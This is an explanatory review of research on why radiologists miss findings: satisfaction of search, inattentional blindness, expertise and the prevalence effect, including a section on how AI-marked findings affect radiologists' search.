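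The timing evidence has a flaw, however. The total time for an image with a nodule includes the time spent examining and reporting the nodule, so if the total stays the same, the reader must have spent less time on everything else. In a 2013 chest CT experiment by Berbaum's group, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices, with no significant difference in the total. Most of these readers were still in training, so experienced radiologists may behave differently.

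In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure search time properly. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles and asked people to find the "ghosts". A scene could contain an obvious face, a well-camouflaged one, both or neither. As in the 1990 experiment, each test scene came in matched versions, so a camouflaged face looked the same whether or not an obvious face was also present. The 60 participants in the main experiment, who were not radiologists, found 58.3% of the camouflaged faces that appeared alone and 48.1% of those that shared a scene with an obvious face.

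Participants who found nothing in a scene with one camouflaged face searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up, while those who found the obvious face but missed the camouflaged one searched for 12.8 seconds, excluding the time they spent reporting the faces they found. People who quit sooner after finding an obvious face tended to show a larger satisfaction of search effect. The correlation was modest (r = −0.32), with quitting time accounting for about 10% of the variation between people. It may understate the link, because each person saw only 12 scenes of each test type, which made individual scores noisy.

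Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the experiment at a conference in Vienna. Their detection rate for camouflaged faces fell from 68.5% to 50.0% when an obvious face was present, and they too stopped searching sooner after finding one. Half of those who reported their experience were residents. The radiologists' training did not prevent the effect, at least in a search for faces among trees.

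Quitting early was a fairly sensible strategy in this task. Only a third of the scenes with an obvious face also had a camouflaged one, and participants had an average of 30 seconds per scene. Radiologists also work under time pressure, and most of their patients don't have a second serious finding. But the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists quit early on real scans, and it doesn't explain the 1998 result, in which they looked at lesions for several seconds and still didn't report them.

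### Looking for more of the same, and running out of memory

Two other explanations could hold even if the reader keeps searching. One is that finding a target biases the reader towards similar targets, which psychologists call a perceptual set. Someone who has just found a nodule may keep looking for round spots and miss a broken rib. The best evidence comes from simulated baggage screening, where Biggs and colleagues used nearly 100 different kinds of target. People missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first in colour or category, and fewest when the two were identical, such as two pistols. They still missed some identical targets, so a biased search can't be the whole explanation.

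The other explanation is that the first target uses up mental resources, such as attention and working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about. Most of the evidence comes from students who searched for the letter T among shapes resembling an L. Adamo and colleagues describe several results:

- Students missed fewer second targets if the first one disappeared from the screen once they had found it, presumably because they no longer had to keep track of it.
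- They were more likely to miss a second target if their eyes landed on it 200–500 milliseconds after landing on the first. People have a similar lapse, the "attentional blink", when they watch a rapid stream of images.
- Clutter around a target did no harm when it was the only one, but it made a second target harder to find.

It isn't clear how far these results apply to radiologists. In the letter searches, people had never looked directly at about half of the second targets they missed, whereas radiologists had looked at most of the ones they missed. Lesions are also often harder to recognise than a letter T.

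Adamo and colleagues propose a theory that combines the explanations, in which people hold an image of what they are looking for, called an attentional template. When they find a target, it becomes the new template, which steers them towards similar targets and takes up working memory. The template fades over time, so people who search for longer recover. Adamo and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is largely untested.

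The fracture experiments are hard to explain with any of these accounts. A broken pelvis looks less like a hairline fracture than another minor fracture does, and it presumably demands more attention, so it should cause more misses. Adamo and colleagues cite a multiple-trauma study in which a major fracture had a larger effect than a minor one, but this conflicts with the 2007 and 2012 results.

Some of the effect measured in psychology experiments was also an artefact of scoring. Researchers often counted only the trials on which a person found the obvious target first, and compared them with trials that had a single hard target. This removes the trials on which the hard target happened to be easy enough to find first. Becker and colleagues worked out how often people should find the hard target after the obvious one if finding the first did no harm. In the version that Hollingworth and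 colleagues used, the expected rate is

hq / (hq + 1 − h)

where h is the detection rate for hard targets that appear alone, and q is the share of trials with both targets found on which the person found the obvious one first. In the forest experiment, h was 0.583 and q was about 0.88, which gives 55%. The observed rate was 46%, so a real effect remained, but it was 9 percentage points instead of the 12 that a naive comparison would suggest. In an earlier set of letter-search data, the correction reduced the effect from 1.63 standard deviations to 0.95.

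### Fewer reports of any kind

Berbaum's group repeated the chest X-ray experiment with digital images and got a different result. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015), 20 radiologists read 64 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. Half contained other abnormalities, such as pneumonia, rib fractures or a collapsed lung. The nodules had no detectable effect on how accurately the radiologists distinguished X-rays with these other abnormalities from those without (P = .93). But when a nodule was present, radiologists were more reluctant to report the other abnormalities (P < .001), so they missed more of them and also gave fewer false positives.

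Two years later, *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern in 20 radiologists at or near the end of a working day. The rates below are the midpoints of the range the researchers calculated across confidence levels, and the last two columns show d′ and the threshold c calculated from these rates.

| | Hit rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
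|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without added nodule | 39% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| With added nodule | 33% | 5% | 1.2 | 1.04 |

The added nodule made these radiologists miss 6 more of every 100 real abnormalities, but it also halved their false positives. Their d′ didn't fall and seems to have risen slightly, though the midpoints are too rough to show this reliably.

Satisfaction of search therefore covers at least two effects. In the 1990 study, the presence of a nodule made radiologists worse at telling abnormal from normal, while in the 2015 study it made them less willing to report what they suspected. Either effect can leave a patient's fracture unreported, but the second is only a shift in the threshold for reporting, like the one that happens when disease is rare.

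The change over time may be smaller than it looks. When Berbaum and colleagues reanalysed their early experiments with newer methods, they found that the nodules had made those readers more reluctant too, as well as less accurate. Only the loss of accuracy had disappeared by 2015. They write that the reason isn't clear, but suggest that changes in training and practice may be responsible. Radiologists had moved from film to digital images, and they relied much more on CT. A radiologist who has reported a nodule may expect the patient to have a CT anyway, and so may not mention a doubtful shadow elsewhere, but the experiment didn't test this.

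A reader who stops early will report fewer real abnormalities and fewer false ones, just like a reader who has become more cautious. In 2015, Berbaum and colleagues argued that radiologists hadn't stopped early, because the nodules didn't change the total inspection time (P = .58). This argument has the same weakness as the one from 1991. If radiologists spent several seconds on the nodule and the total didn't change, they spent less time on the rest of the chest, so a shorter search could explain part of what looks like reluctance. In the forest experiment, participants clicked on places with no face slightly less often when a scene had two faces (3.2% of trials) than when it had one (4.6%), which fits either explanation.

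### Search aids and findings marked by AI

Attempts to prevent these misses have mostly failed. *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016) notes that an earlier checklist had shown no benefit, though readers had to turn away from the image to use it. The satisfaction-of-search effect was smaller in an experiment in which radiologists said aloud what they were examining. Injecting a contrast dye, which makes some structures stand out, made the problem worse. The researchers suspected the bright areas drew attention away from abnormalities elsewhere.

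Software that marks suspicious spots might distract readers in the same way. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, tested this with a system that never made a mistake. Sixteen readers saw 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule, which the system always marked. They reported more of the nodules than readers in an earlier experiment without prompts. But the added nodules made them worse at detecting abnormalities already present in the X-rays, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.68 to 0.65.

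This loss did not differ significantly from the loss in the earlier experiment (P = .52), so a nodule that a computer points out may distract radiologists about as much as one they find themselves. But the two groups of readers were in different experiments, and the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The prompts also seemed to make readers stricter about reporting anything else (P = .052). Berbaum and colleagues suggest that the readers may have searched less for the native abnormalities.

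Modern AI seems to narrow the search in some settings. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 breast radiologists read screening mammograms with and without an AI system while an eye tracker followed their gaze. With the AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds looking at lesions, up from 4.4, according to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*. Sensitivity and specificity were about the same either way. In another eye-tracking study, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), AI suggestions changed how radiologists searched only when the suggestions were wrong. A radiologist who searches less of the breast could miss a second cancer, but gaze coverage alone doesn't show that this happened.

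Other researchers expect AI to reduce satisfaction of search. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, a study of cancers that had spread to the liver, found that radiologists who reported only suspicious lesions detected more of them with AI. The study suggests that the AI's prompts prevented oversights after radiologists had found an obvious lesion. But a prompt helps with any lesion the radiologist would have overlooked, whatever the reason, so the improvement isn't evidence about satisfaction of search specifically. The AI on its own detected 71% of the lesions and did poorly on those under 5 mm, so radiologists still have to find the rest without a prompt.

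AI could plausibly help when it marks both lesions and do harm when it marks only one. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a hypothetical radiologist who agrees with an AI about a suspicious mass in one breast, stops searching, and misses a small cluster of calcium specks in the other. The recent studies don't measure how often this happens. To find out, researchers would need to show radiologists the same unmarked lesion in three conditions: alone, with a second lesion that the AI has marked, and with that second lesion left unmarked.

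## Failing to notice unexpected objects: inattentional blindness

People can miss things they had no reason to look for, even large ones in plain view, because they are concentrating on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. It differs from satisfaction of search, in which radiologists miss the kind of thing they were looking for. In the most famous demonstration of inattentional blindness, from 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video and count how often the players in white shirts passed a basketball. About half didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

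Many medical cases resemble inattentional blindness. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, mention a patient who lived for 12 years with a 15 cm catheter fragment that doctors had left behind, although they had several chances to spot it on X-rays and CT scans. But a single case rarely reveals why people overlooked something. *Secondary Spontaneous Pneumothorax in Asthma*, a report on a collapsed lung that doctors were slow to diagnose, offers inattentional blindness, satisfaction of search and confirmation bias as explanations for the same delay.

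### A strict definition

Hults and colleagues, who include Simons, set three conditions for an experiment on inattentional blindness:

- The object is entirely unexpected. Someone who has spotted one odd object may start looking for others, so only the first one counts.
- People can do their task without noticing the object. If a radiologist's instructions are to look for a fracture and report anything else unusual, a tumour is part of the task.
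- The researchers ask people directly whether they noticed the object, or record an action that could only mean they did. An eye tracker isn't enough, because people can look at something without noticing it.

People who suspect that something extra might appear keep some attention free for it. If they still miss it, Hults and colleagues call this a failure of divided attention rather than inattentional blindness. The two are equally bad for the patient, but their remedies may differ. People who score well on tests of attention and working memory tend to be better at dividing their attention, so a hospital could in principle hire for this ability. But a meta-analysis of 74 samples found little sign that such people notice unexpected objects more often.

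The definition is hard to apply to radiologists. Each participant can supply only one useful trial, because anyone asked about a gorilla will look for gorillas afterwards. Most samples are therefore small and the percentages are rough. Radiologists also have a duty to report any serious abnormality, whatever the reason for the scan, so a tumour in an odd place is never entirely unexpected. A gorilla is unexpected, but it has no clinical relevance. Hults and colleagues reviewed 14 articles on inattentional blindness in medicine and found some reason for doubt in every one.

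### The gorilla in the lung scan

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search the lung CTs of five patients for nodules, a familiar task. Each scan had about ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers had also inserted a picture of a gorilla close to a nodule. The gorilla was about the size of a matchbook, or 48 times the size of the average nodule. It faded in and out over five of the scan's 239 images and was fully visible only in the middle one of those five (Hughes, 2013, *When Experts Go Blind*).

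Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report the gorilla. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 looked straight at it. A control experiment confirmed that people could see the gorilla when they were looking for it. Some later accounts exaggerate the result. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, for example, states that all the radiologists looked at the gorilla.

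The result is also a reason not to treat every long look at a missed object as a decision error, since it is unlikely that any of these radiologists considered the gorilla and judged it to be normal lung.

Of the radiology experiments that Hults and colleagues reviewed, this one comes closest to meeting their definition of inattentional blindness. The radiologists had no reason to expect a gorilla, they could find nodules without noticing it, and the researchers asked them about it. The one objection is that Drew and colleagues asked three increasingly specific questions and did not say which answers counted as noticing.

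The experiment also included 25 people with no medical training. They found only 12% of the nodules, compared with 55% for the radiologists, and none of them noticed the gorilla. Researchers have cited this as evidence that expertise helps, but only four people noticed the gorilla at all. If radiologists and laypeople had been equally likely to notice it, all four would still have been radiologists about one time in 20.

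Later gorilla experiments had more participants but looser designs. In an online survey of 699 anaesthetists and residents, only 34 (4.9%) reported a gorilla's head inside the shadow of the heart on a chest X-ray. But the survey asked for "remarkable findings", so spotting an odd shape in the heart was part of their task. It also asked only whether they had any comments on the case, so some may have seen the gorilla without mentioning it. In another experiment, 51 chiropractic students viewed 20 X-rays, three of which contained a gorilla. Only the first gorilla was a proper test, and Hults and colleagues could work out only that either 80% or 90% of students missed it.

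### A missing collarbone and a breast mass

A gorilla is irrelevant to a patient's health, so these experiments don't show whether radiologists would overlook something they should report. In an earlier study by Potchen, about 60% of radiologists reviewing a set of chest X-rays didn't notice that one was missing a collarbone, according to Hughes. This isn't a clean example of inattentional blindness, because radiologists should check the bones on a chest X-ray, and a missing bone leaves nothing on the image to attract attention.

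In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) designed a closer equivalent of the gorilla experiment. Fifty radiologists, half of them residents, marked every lung nodule of 3 mm or more on seven chest CTs. The last scan came from a patient who also had swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, which was visible on 17 of the 66 slices. The radiologists had received no instructions about whether to look for anything besides nodules.

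After the last scan, the researchers asked each radiologist whether it had seemed different from the others and whether they had noticed any other medically relevant findings. They then asked directly about signs of breast cancer and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the 50 radiologists (66%) had missed the mass, and 15 (30%) had missed the swollen nodes.

To check that both were visible, Williams and colleagues showed 30 other radiologists the same scan and a normal one online. This group marked the abnormalities they saw using a checklist that included lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia and blood clots in the lung. Only one (3%) missed the mass and three (10%) missed the swollen nodes. Nobody ticked either for the normal scan.

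The list broadens the search and names the breast mass, so an unexpected object becomes one of five things to check for. It may also have made radiologists more willing to report abnormalities in general. Fourteen of the 30 ticked pneumonia, which Williams and colleagues don't mention among the patient's conditions. The second group also had an easier job, with two scans to read instead of seven and no nodules to click on, and only a sixth of them were residents.

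The comparison therefore shows that the mass was easy to see for a radiologist who knew to check for one. It doesn't show how many would have missed it while reading the scan as they would for a real patient, with no list and no instruction to mark nodules, because neither group read it that way. The figure is probably between 3% and 66%. Both groups also saw the scan only at the brightness and contrast settings for lungs, whereas in ordinary work a radiologist can switch to settings that show soft tissue better.

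Hults and colleagues also caution that the mass may not have been wholly unexpected, because radiologists sometimes come across breast masses on chest scans. They add that the scan contained two unexpected abnormalities, so a radiologist who noticed the swollen nodes might have started looking for other signs of cancer, or might have stopped looking. The 66% is also based on one patient's mass, and the figure could be quite different for another tumour in another place.

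### Unexpected findings in ordinary practice

Hospital records show that radiologists do miss breast cancers on chest scans. For *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* (2023), Park, Kim and colleagues searched one Korean hospital's records for women who had a chest CT 3 to 18 months before being diagnosed with breast cancer. The cancer was visible on the scans of 84 women, but the original report did not mention it for 54 of them (64%). These 54 women began treatment a median of 6.7 months after the scan, compared with 2.3 months for the women whose cancer was reported.

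The similarity between 64% and the 66% in the breast-mass experiment is a coincidence. The cancers missed in the hospital averaged 9 mm across, about a tenth of the diameter of the mass in the experiment, and many were barely brighter than the tissue around them. Cancers smaller than 9 mm were more likely to go unreported. Radiologists would probably have missed some of these cancers no matter how carefully they looked at the breast.

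Three chest radiologists then reread the scans with instructions to concentrate on the breasts, and they missed only 6, 8 and 17 of the cancers. Hindsight probably helped them, as it does in reviews of old mammograms, because they knew that most of the women had cancer (84 of the 91 scans).

The reason for the scan seems to have mattered too. Radiologists missed 12 of 33 breast cancers in women scanned because of lung cancer, but 32 of 38 in women scanned because of some other cancer. Many scans in the second group were presumably checks for spread to the lungs, a task much like the nodule search in the experiment. Park and colleagues didn't test whether this similarity explains the difference, and the cancers in the two groups may also have differed in size.

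A study of brain scans compared routine and targeted reading more directly. Neuroradiologists who routinely read the MRI scans of 60 patients missed known lesions in 21 of them (35%). Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients, missing fewer than 8%. Hults and colleagues cite these results as a possible example of inattentional blindness, but a neuroradiologist reading a brain scan is presumably prepared to find a lesion, so the results may reflect divided attention more.

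### What people are prepared to notice

Whether people notice an unexpected object depends heavily on their attentional set, the features they are prepared to notice in a given task. In an online experiment in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker et al., 2025), people watched black and white squares move inside a box and counted how often the squares of one colour bounced off its edges, ignoring the other colour. An extra shape then crossed the screen for five seconds. When it was the colour they were following, 29% of people failed to report it, compared with 87% when it was the colour they were ignoring.

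On a lung CT, nodules are small and bright, whereas the gorilla was large and dark. Radiologists who had spent several scans looking for white spots were probably filtering out dark shapes, much as the people who followed white squares filtered out black ones. This would explain why the gorilla's size did little to help them notice it.

Location may matter in the same way. In the breast-mass experiment, the swollen lymph nodes were inside the chest wall, where the radiologists were searching for nodules, while the much larger mass was outside it. Williams and colleagues suggest that this is why radiologists missed the mass more than twice as often as the nodes. The mass and the nodes also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

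Some evidence suggests that training changes what radiologists are prepared to notice. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, radiologists briefly saw a chest X-ray before doing an unrelated detection task. If the X-ray had a nodule on one side, their attention shifted to that side. People without medical training showed no such shift. Radiologists' attention seems to go to nodules out of habit, even when the task doesn't involve them.

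It is less clear that telling radiologists what to look for makes them miss other things. In a 2022 experiment that Hults and colleagues review, readers examined a set of abdominal CTs. One group believed the patients were going to donate a kidney, and the other believed they were going to donate part of the liver. Readers searched the relevant organ more thoroughly, but they found about as many abnormalities in the other one. They detected only 44% of the abnormalities overall. The readers knew they had to report anything of concern, so they may have deliberately checked both organs. Marking nodules is a narrower task, which may be why radiologists miss other things while doing it.

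Displays that guide surgeons can also make them more likely to miss unexpected objects. In one experiment, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through the nose of a model cadaver that contained a stray screw and a misplaced optic nerve. Twelve of the 17 who used an ordinary display noticed at least one of these, compared with one of the 15 whose display also outlined the arteries and nerves, although the second group steered more accurately. Surgeons in a later experiment showed no such effect when they watched a video instead of handling the equipment, so the extra work of using the display may have been partly responsible.

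People's attention can apparently become set for a level of difficulty, as well as for a colour or a place. In *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness* (2025), Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues had 25 people search for a circle among rings with a tiny gap. The participants missed 37% of the circles in 32 difficult trials. On the next trial, the researchers made the gaps five times wider without warning, so the circle stood out, but 36% of people still missed it. After that, the miss rate for the easy displays fell to 5%.

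This result doesn't fit the strict definition of inattentional blindness, because people were looking for the circle. It suggests that people can miss an obvious target because they are searching in a way suited to subtle ones. A radiologist who has read a long run of scans with faint nodules might likewise miss a conspicuous tumour in the next patient. However, the participants weren't radiologists, and each could be surprised only once.

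### Whether expertise protects

Expertise could plausibly help or hurt. An expert finds the main task easier and so may have attention to spare for other things. An expert has also learned what to ignore. Experiments have found differences in both directions:

| People compared | Unexpected object or event | More expert people who noticed | Less expert people who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists and laypeople | Gorilla in a lung CT | 17% (4 of 24) | 0% (0 of 25) |
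| Police officers and trainees | Gun on a car's dashboard | 67% | 42% |
| Resuscitation experts and people with basic or no training | Disconnected oxygen supply | 30% (13 of 43) | 20% (11 of 56) |
| Anaesthetists and medical students | Patient's head moving during surgery | 42% (13 of 31) | 83% (38 of 46) |
| Fingerprint analysts and novices | Small gorilla at the edge of a print | 30% (6 of 20) | 20% (4 of 20) |
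| Fingerprint analysts and novices | Large gorilla across most of a print | 10% (2 of 20) | 45% (9 of 20) |

The last two rows come from an Australian experiment with 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices. They compared six pairs of prints and judged whether each pair came from the same finger. One print in the last pair contained a gorilla. For half the participants, it was a small silhouette in a smudged or unremarkable area near the edge. For the others, it covered nearly the whole print and was outlined by thickened ridges, as if the finger had pressed harder there.

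The analysts judged 93% of the pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the novices, and never declared a match between prints from different fingers. They also spent about twice as long on the pair with the gorilla (108 seconds, compared with 55), but were still less likely than the novices to notice the large gorilla.

The researchers argue that the analysts missed the large gorilla because filtering out irrelevant information is part of their expertise. The same finger leaves thicker or thinner ridges depending on how hard it presses, so analysts have to learn to disregard ridge thickness and look at the details that distinguish one finger from another. The large gorilla was made entirely of differences in ridge thickness, which analysts have trained themselves to ignore. Novices didn't know that ridge thickness was unimportant, so they had no reason to ignore it.

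There are other possible explanations for the difference between analysts and novices. The analysts were on average 43 years old and the novices 22, and inattentional blindness may increase with age. Analysts may also have tried harder at the main task, or felt sillier mentioning a gorilla. The researchers reply that any of these should also have made the analysts worse at noticing the small gorilla, but they noticed it slightly more often than the novices. This argument is reasonable, but each percentage is based on only 20 people. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only people who mentioned the gorilla during the comparison, before anyone asked.

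The anaesthetists are a second example of filtering. They and the medical students watched a video of an operation and reported anything abnormal. The students were twice as likely as the anaesthetists to notice the patient's head moving, perhaps because they had less idea of which events an anaesthetist should care about. A gun on a dashboard is different, because watching for weapons is part of a police officer's job. Expertise may make people more likely to notice things that resemble what they have learned to look for, and more likely to miss things that resemble what they have learned to ignore. This would explain much of the disagreement between these experiments, but researchers have proposed it mostly after seeing the results, and most of the samples are too small to test it.

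In the breast-mass experiment, radiologists who missed the mass had worked for about as many years as those who saw it, and specialists in chest imaging did no better than other radiologists. Williams and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favoured no difference in years of experience by about three to one, which is moderate evidence at best. The evidence on how many chest CTs the radiologists read per week was inconclusive.

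Williams and colleagues conclude that expertise doesn't protect against inattentional blindness. Their data support a narrower claim, that additional years of experience don't help much among people who have already trained in radiology. They didn't test laypeople, and that comparison would be hard to interpret, since someone who has never seen a chest CT may not know what a normal breast looks like on one. More experience could also matter in a way this experiment wasn't designed to detect. Hults and colleagues suggest that training may change how people search, so that they come to expect things they once wouldn't have. A radiologist who has learned to check the breasts on every chest CT would no longer rely on luck to notice a mass there.

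Hughes, like the fingerprint researchers, defends narrow attention, arguing that radiologists are useful because they can focus intensely. If more of them had noticed the gorilla, Hughes argues, they would necessarily have been concentrating less on finding cancer. The breast-mass experiment gives some evidence against this. Radiologists who noticed the mass found about as many lung nodules as those who missed it, and the Bayes factor again favoured no difference by about three to one. Individual radiologists might still face a trade-off, though. If those who noticed the mass were better readers, they could have missed a few extra nodules by looking around more and still matched their colleagues. Researchers would have to compare the same radiologists under narrow and broad instructions to detect this.

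### Whether people who report nothing have seen nothing

All of these experiments rely on what people report. If a radiologist answers "no" when asked about a gorilla, researchers usually conclude that the radiologist was not aware of it. Nartker and colleagues object that the answer also depends on how sure a person must be before saying "yes", as in any yes-or-no judgement about a faint signal. People may have glimpsed something but not felt sure enough to mention it, or they may worry that admitting they saw it would suggest they had neglected their task.

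They tested this in five online experiments with more than 25,000 people in total. In one, participants judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared near the edge of the display at the same time as the cross. When the researchers asked whether anything unusual had appeared, 29% of people answered "no". The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had denied noticing anything, 64% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That could mean that about 27% of them knew the side and the rest guessed, or that many had a vague impression of it. In a larger version, even people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance.

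Nartker and colleagues also asked people who had been shown no extra object whether they had noticed one, which gave a false-positive rate. In their largest experiment with moving shapes, 7% of these people said they had noticed something, compared with 71% of those who had been shown an extra object. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 2.0 and a threshold (c) of 0.45, which means people leaned towards answering "no". With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, about 84% of those shown an object would have reported it, and about 16% of the others would have reported one that wasn't there. Reluctance to answer "yes" could therefore account for nearly half of the misses in this experiment.

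But people who denied noticing anything retained much weaker traces of the object. In the same experiment, their d′ was 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its shape, equivalent to choosing correctly about 52% and 55% of the time. They recalled which side it had been on no better than chance. Of Nartker and colleagues' tasks, following moving shapes for many seconds is the most like scrolling through a CT, and in this task people who answered "no" retained almost nothing that would be useful to a doctor.

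The meaning of the traces is also uncertain. Nartker and colleagues think that people were dimly aware of the object, but they acknowledge that the information could be unconscious. Other psychologists have proposed that people see the object but forget it before anyone asks, and the results are compatible with some forgetting. The results don't show which individuals saw something, because each person answered about only one object and some people in any group will guess correctly.

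If the objection holds for radiologists, the 20 who didn't report the gorilla were not all completely blind to it. Some may have noticed a dark patch and thought it not worth mentioning. A more specific question could then recover some of what a radiologist has partly seen. For example, "Which breast looks more suspicious?" might get a better answer than "Did you notice anything else?" However, Nartker and colleagues didn't test radiologists or medical images, and a patient whose tumour is left out of the report is no better off if the radiologist partly saw it.

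Direct questions can also make the number of radiologists who missed a finding look too low. Of the 17 radiologists who told Williams and colleagues that the last scan showed signs of breast cancer, two had just denied noticing any medically relevant finding besides the nodules. The question may have reminded them of the mass or led them to guess that there was one. If both guessed, the share who missed the mass rises from 66% to 70%.

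## Why rare findings are missed more often

Radiologists miss a larger share of the cases of a disease when fewer of their patients have it. This is called the prevalence effect, and it applies even to diseases they are looking for. A radiologist who reads screening mammograms looks for breast cancer all day, although only three or four of every 1,000 women screened have it. The gorilla in the lung CT was a different problem because radiologists don't expect to find gorillas in a scan, as Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) point out in *Normal blindness*. Incidental findings, such as pneumonia on a scan ordered to look for lung cancer, fall between these two cases.

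The distinction matters for prevention. Nearly all radiologists saw the large breast mass once a checklist mentioned it, but screening radiologists already know to look for cancer, so reminding them to do so gives them no new information.

### Rare targets in the laboratory

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, with Horowitz and Kenner, asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

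In a later experiment, which Wolfe described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers searched bags for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of these threats when half of the bags contained one and about 40% when 2% did. The guns and knives were the same in both cases, so the rare targets weren't harder to see.

One early explanation was that people get so used to pressing the "nothing there" key that they press it by mistake. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people caught many of their errors when they could correct their last answer. But Kunar cites several later experiments in which researchers removed such slips and people still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

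Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that when targets become rare, people require more evidence before reporting one and give up sooner when they haven't found one. Eye tracking provides evidence that they give up sooner. People searching for rare targets moved their eyes less and more often failed to look at the target at all.

Both habits are sensible in ordinary life. Wolfe compares the task to looking for lions. Someone in a city park wouldn't search for long or shout at a glimpse of light brown fur, but on safari the same person might search all day and shout immediately at such a glimpse. Wolfe also argues that people have little voluntary control over these habits, so telling themselves that a rare target is important doesn't help much.

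### Cancers slipped into a screening clinic

The effect is hard to test on radiologists because, at a realistic prevalence, they would have to read thousands of normal mammograms to encounter a useful number of cancers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) solved this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* by hiding test cases in the ordinary work of a Boston hospital.

The researchers chose 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Radiologists had found some of the cancers at screening, and biopsies had confirmed them. Others were on mammograms taken a year or two before the diagnosis, which a radiologist had read as negative although the cancer was visible in retrospect. The women in the normal cases had shown no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

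The researchers gave each of the 100 cases a fictitious name and record and added them to the screening queue over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer in the queue only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen breast radiologists had consented to take part. Each case went to one of them, so each read only seven or eight, and none reported recognising a test case as out of place.

Nine months after the last case, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half of the cases now contained cancer.

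| | Clinic (about 1% prevalence) | Laboratory (50% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False positives on normal cases | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant (p < 0.005), but the difference in false positives was not. The clinic's 30% miss rate is 15 misses out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. The researchers picked the cases, and some were cancers that a radiologist had already missed, so 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate.

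All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. Poor images or invisible tumours therefore can't explain all the misses. But this is weaker evidence for the prevalence effect than it seems, because any reader sometimes overlooks a cancer that others would see. If six readers each have an 88% chance of finding a cancer, all six will find it 46% of the time (0.88⁶), which is almost exactly seven out of 15. The difference between the overall miss rates, 30% in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory, is stronger evidence.

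The main weakness of the experiment is that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues reply that any other cause would have to make radiologists worse when they believed they were reading for real patients, whereas they would expect motivation to make radiologists better. They also note that prevalence experiments usually produce this pattern of more misses and somewhat fewer false positives.

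This reply addresses motivation, but not interruptions or radiologists knowing they are being tested. Radiologists in a laboratory also have less reason to avoid false positives, because no healthy woman will be called back for more tests. That alone could make them more likely to report cancer.

The readers also differed, with 14 radiologists in the clinic and six in the laboratory. Those six had done 41% of the clinic readings, and the pattern was the same when the researchers counted only those readings, though with less statistical power. Some radiologists might also have remembered cases from the clinic, but none reported this, and the comparison excludes laboratory readings of cases that the same radiologist had already seen.

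Evans and colleagues argue that a cleaner experiment is impossible, because radiologists would have noticed immediately if the researchers had added enough cancer cases to the clinic's workload to reach a prevalence of even 10%. They suggest also inserting cases at the next stage of care, where doctors examine women with suspicious mammograms and cancer is much more common.

### The best threshold when disease is rare

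A stricter threshold for rare diseases isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose that correct readings cost nothing, and that the reader wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible. If the reader reports disease, the expected cost is the chance that the patient is healthy times the cost of a false positive. If the reader reports nothing, it is the chance that the patient is diseased times the cost of a miss. Reporting is therefore better when

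P(diseased) / P(healthy) > cost of a false positive / cost of a miss

where both probabilities take account of what the reader sees in the scan. By Bayes' theorem, the left side equals the likelihood ratio times p/(1 − p). The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such evidence appears in diseased scans than in healthy ones, and p is the prevalence. The reader should therefore report disease when

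likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false positive / cost of a miss)

If the two errors are equally harmful and half of the patients are diseased (p = 0.5), the right side is 1, so the reader should report anything that looks more like disease than health. If one patient in 100 is diseased (p = 0.01), the right side is 99, so the evidence must be 99 times more typical of disease than of health, because there are 99 healthy patients for each diseased one.

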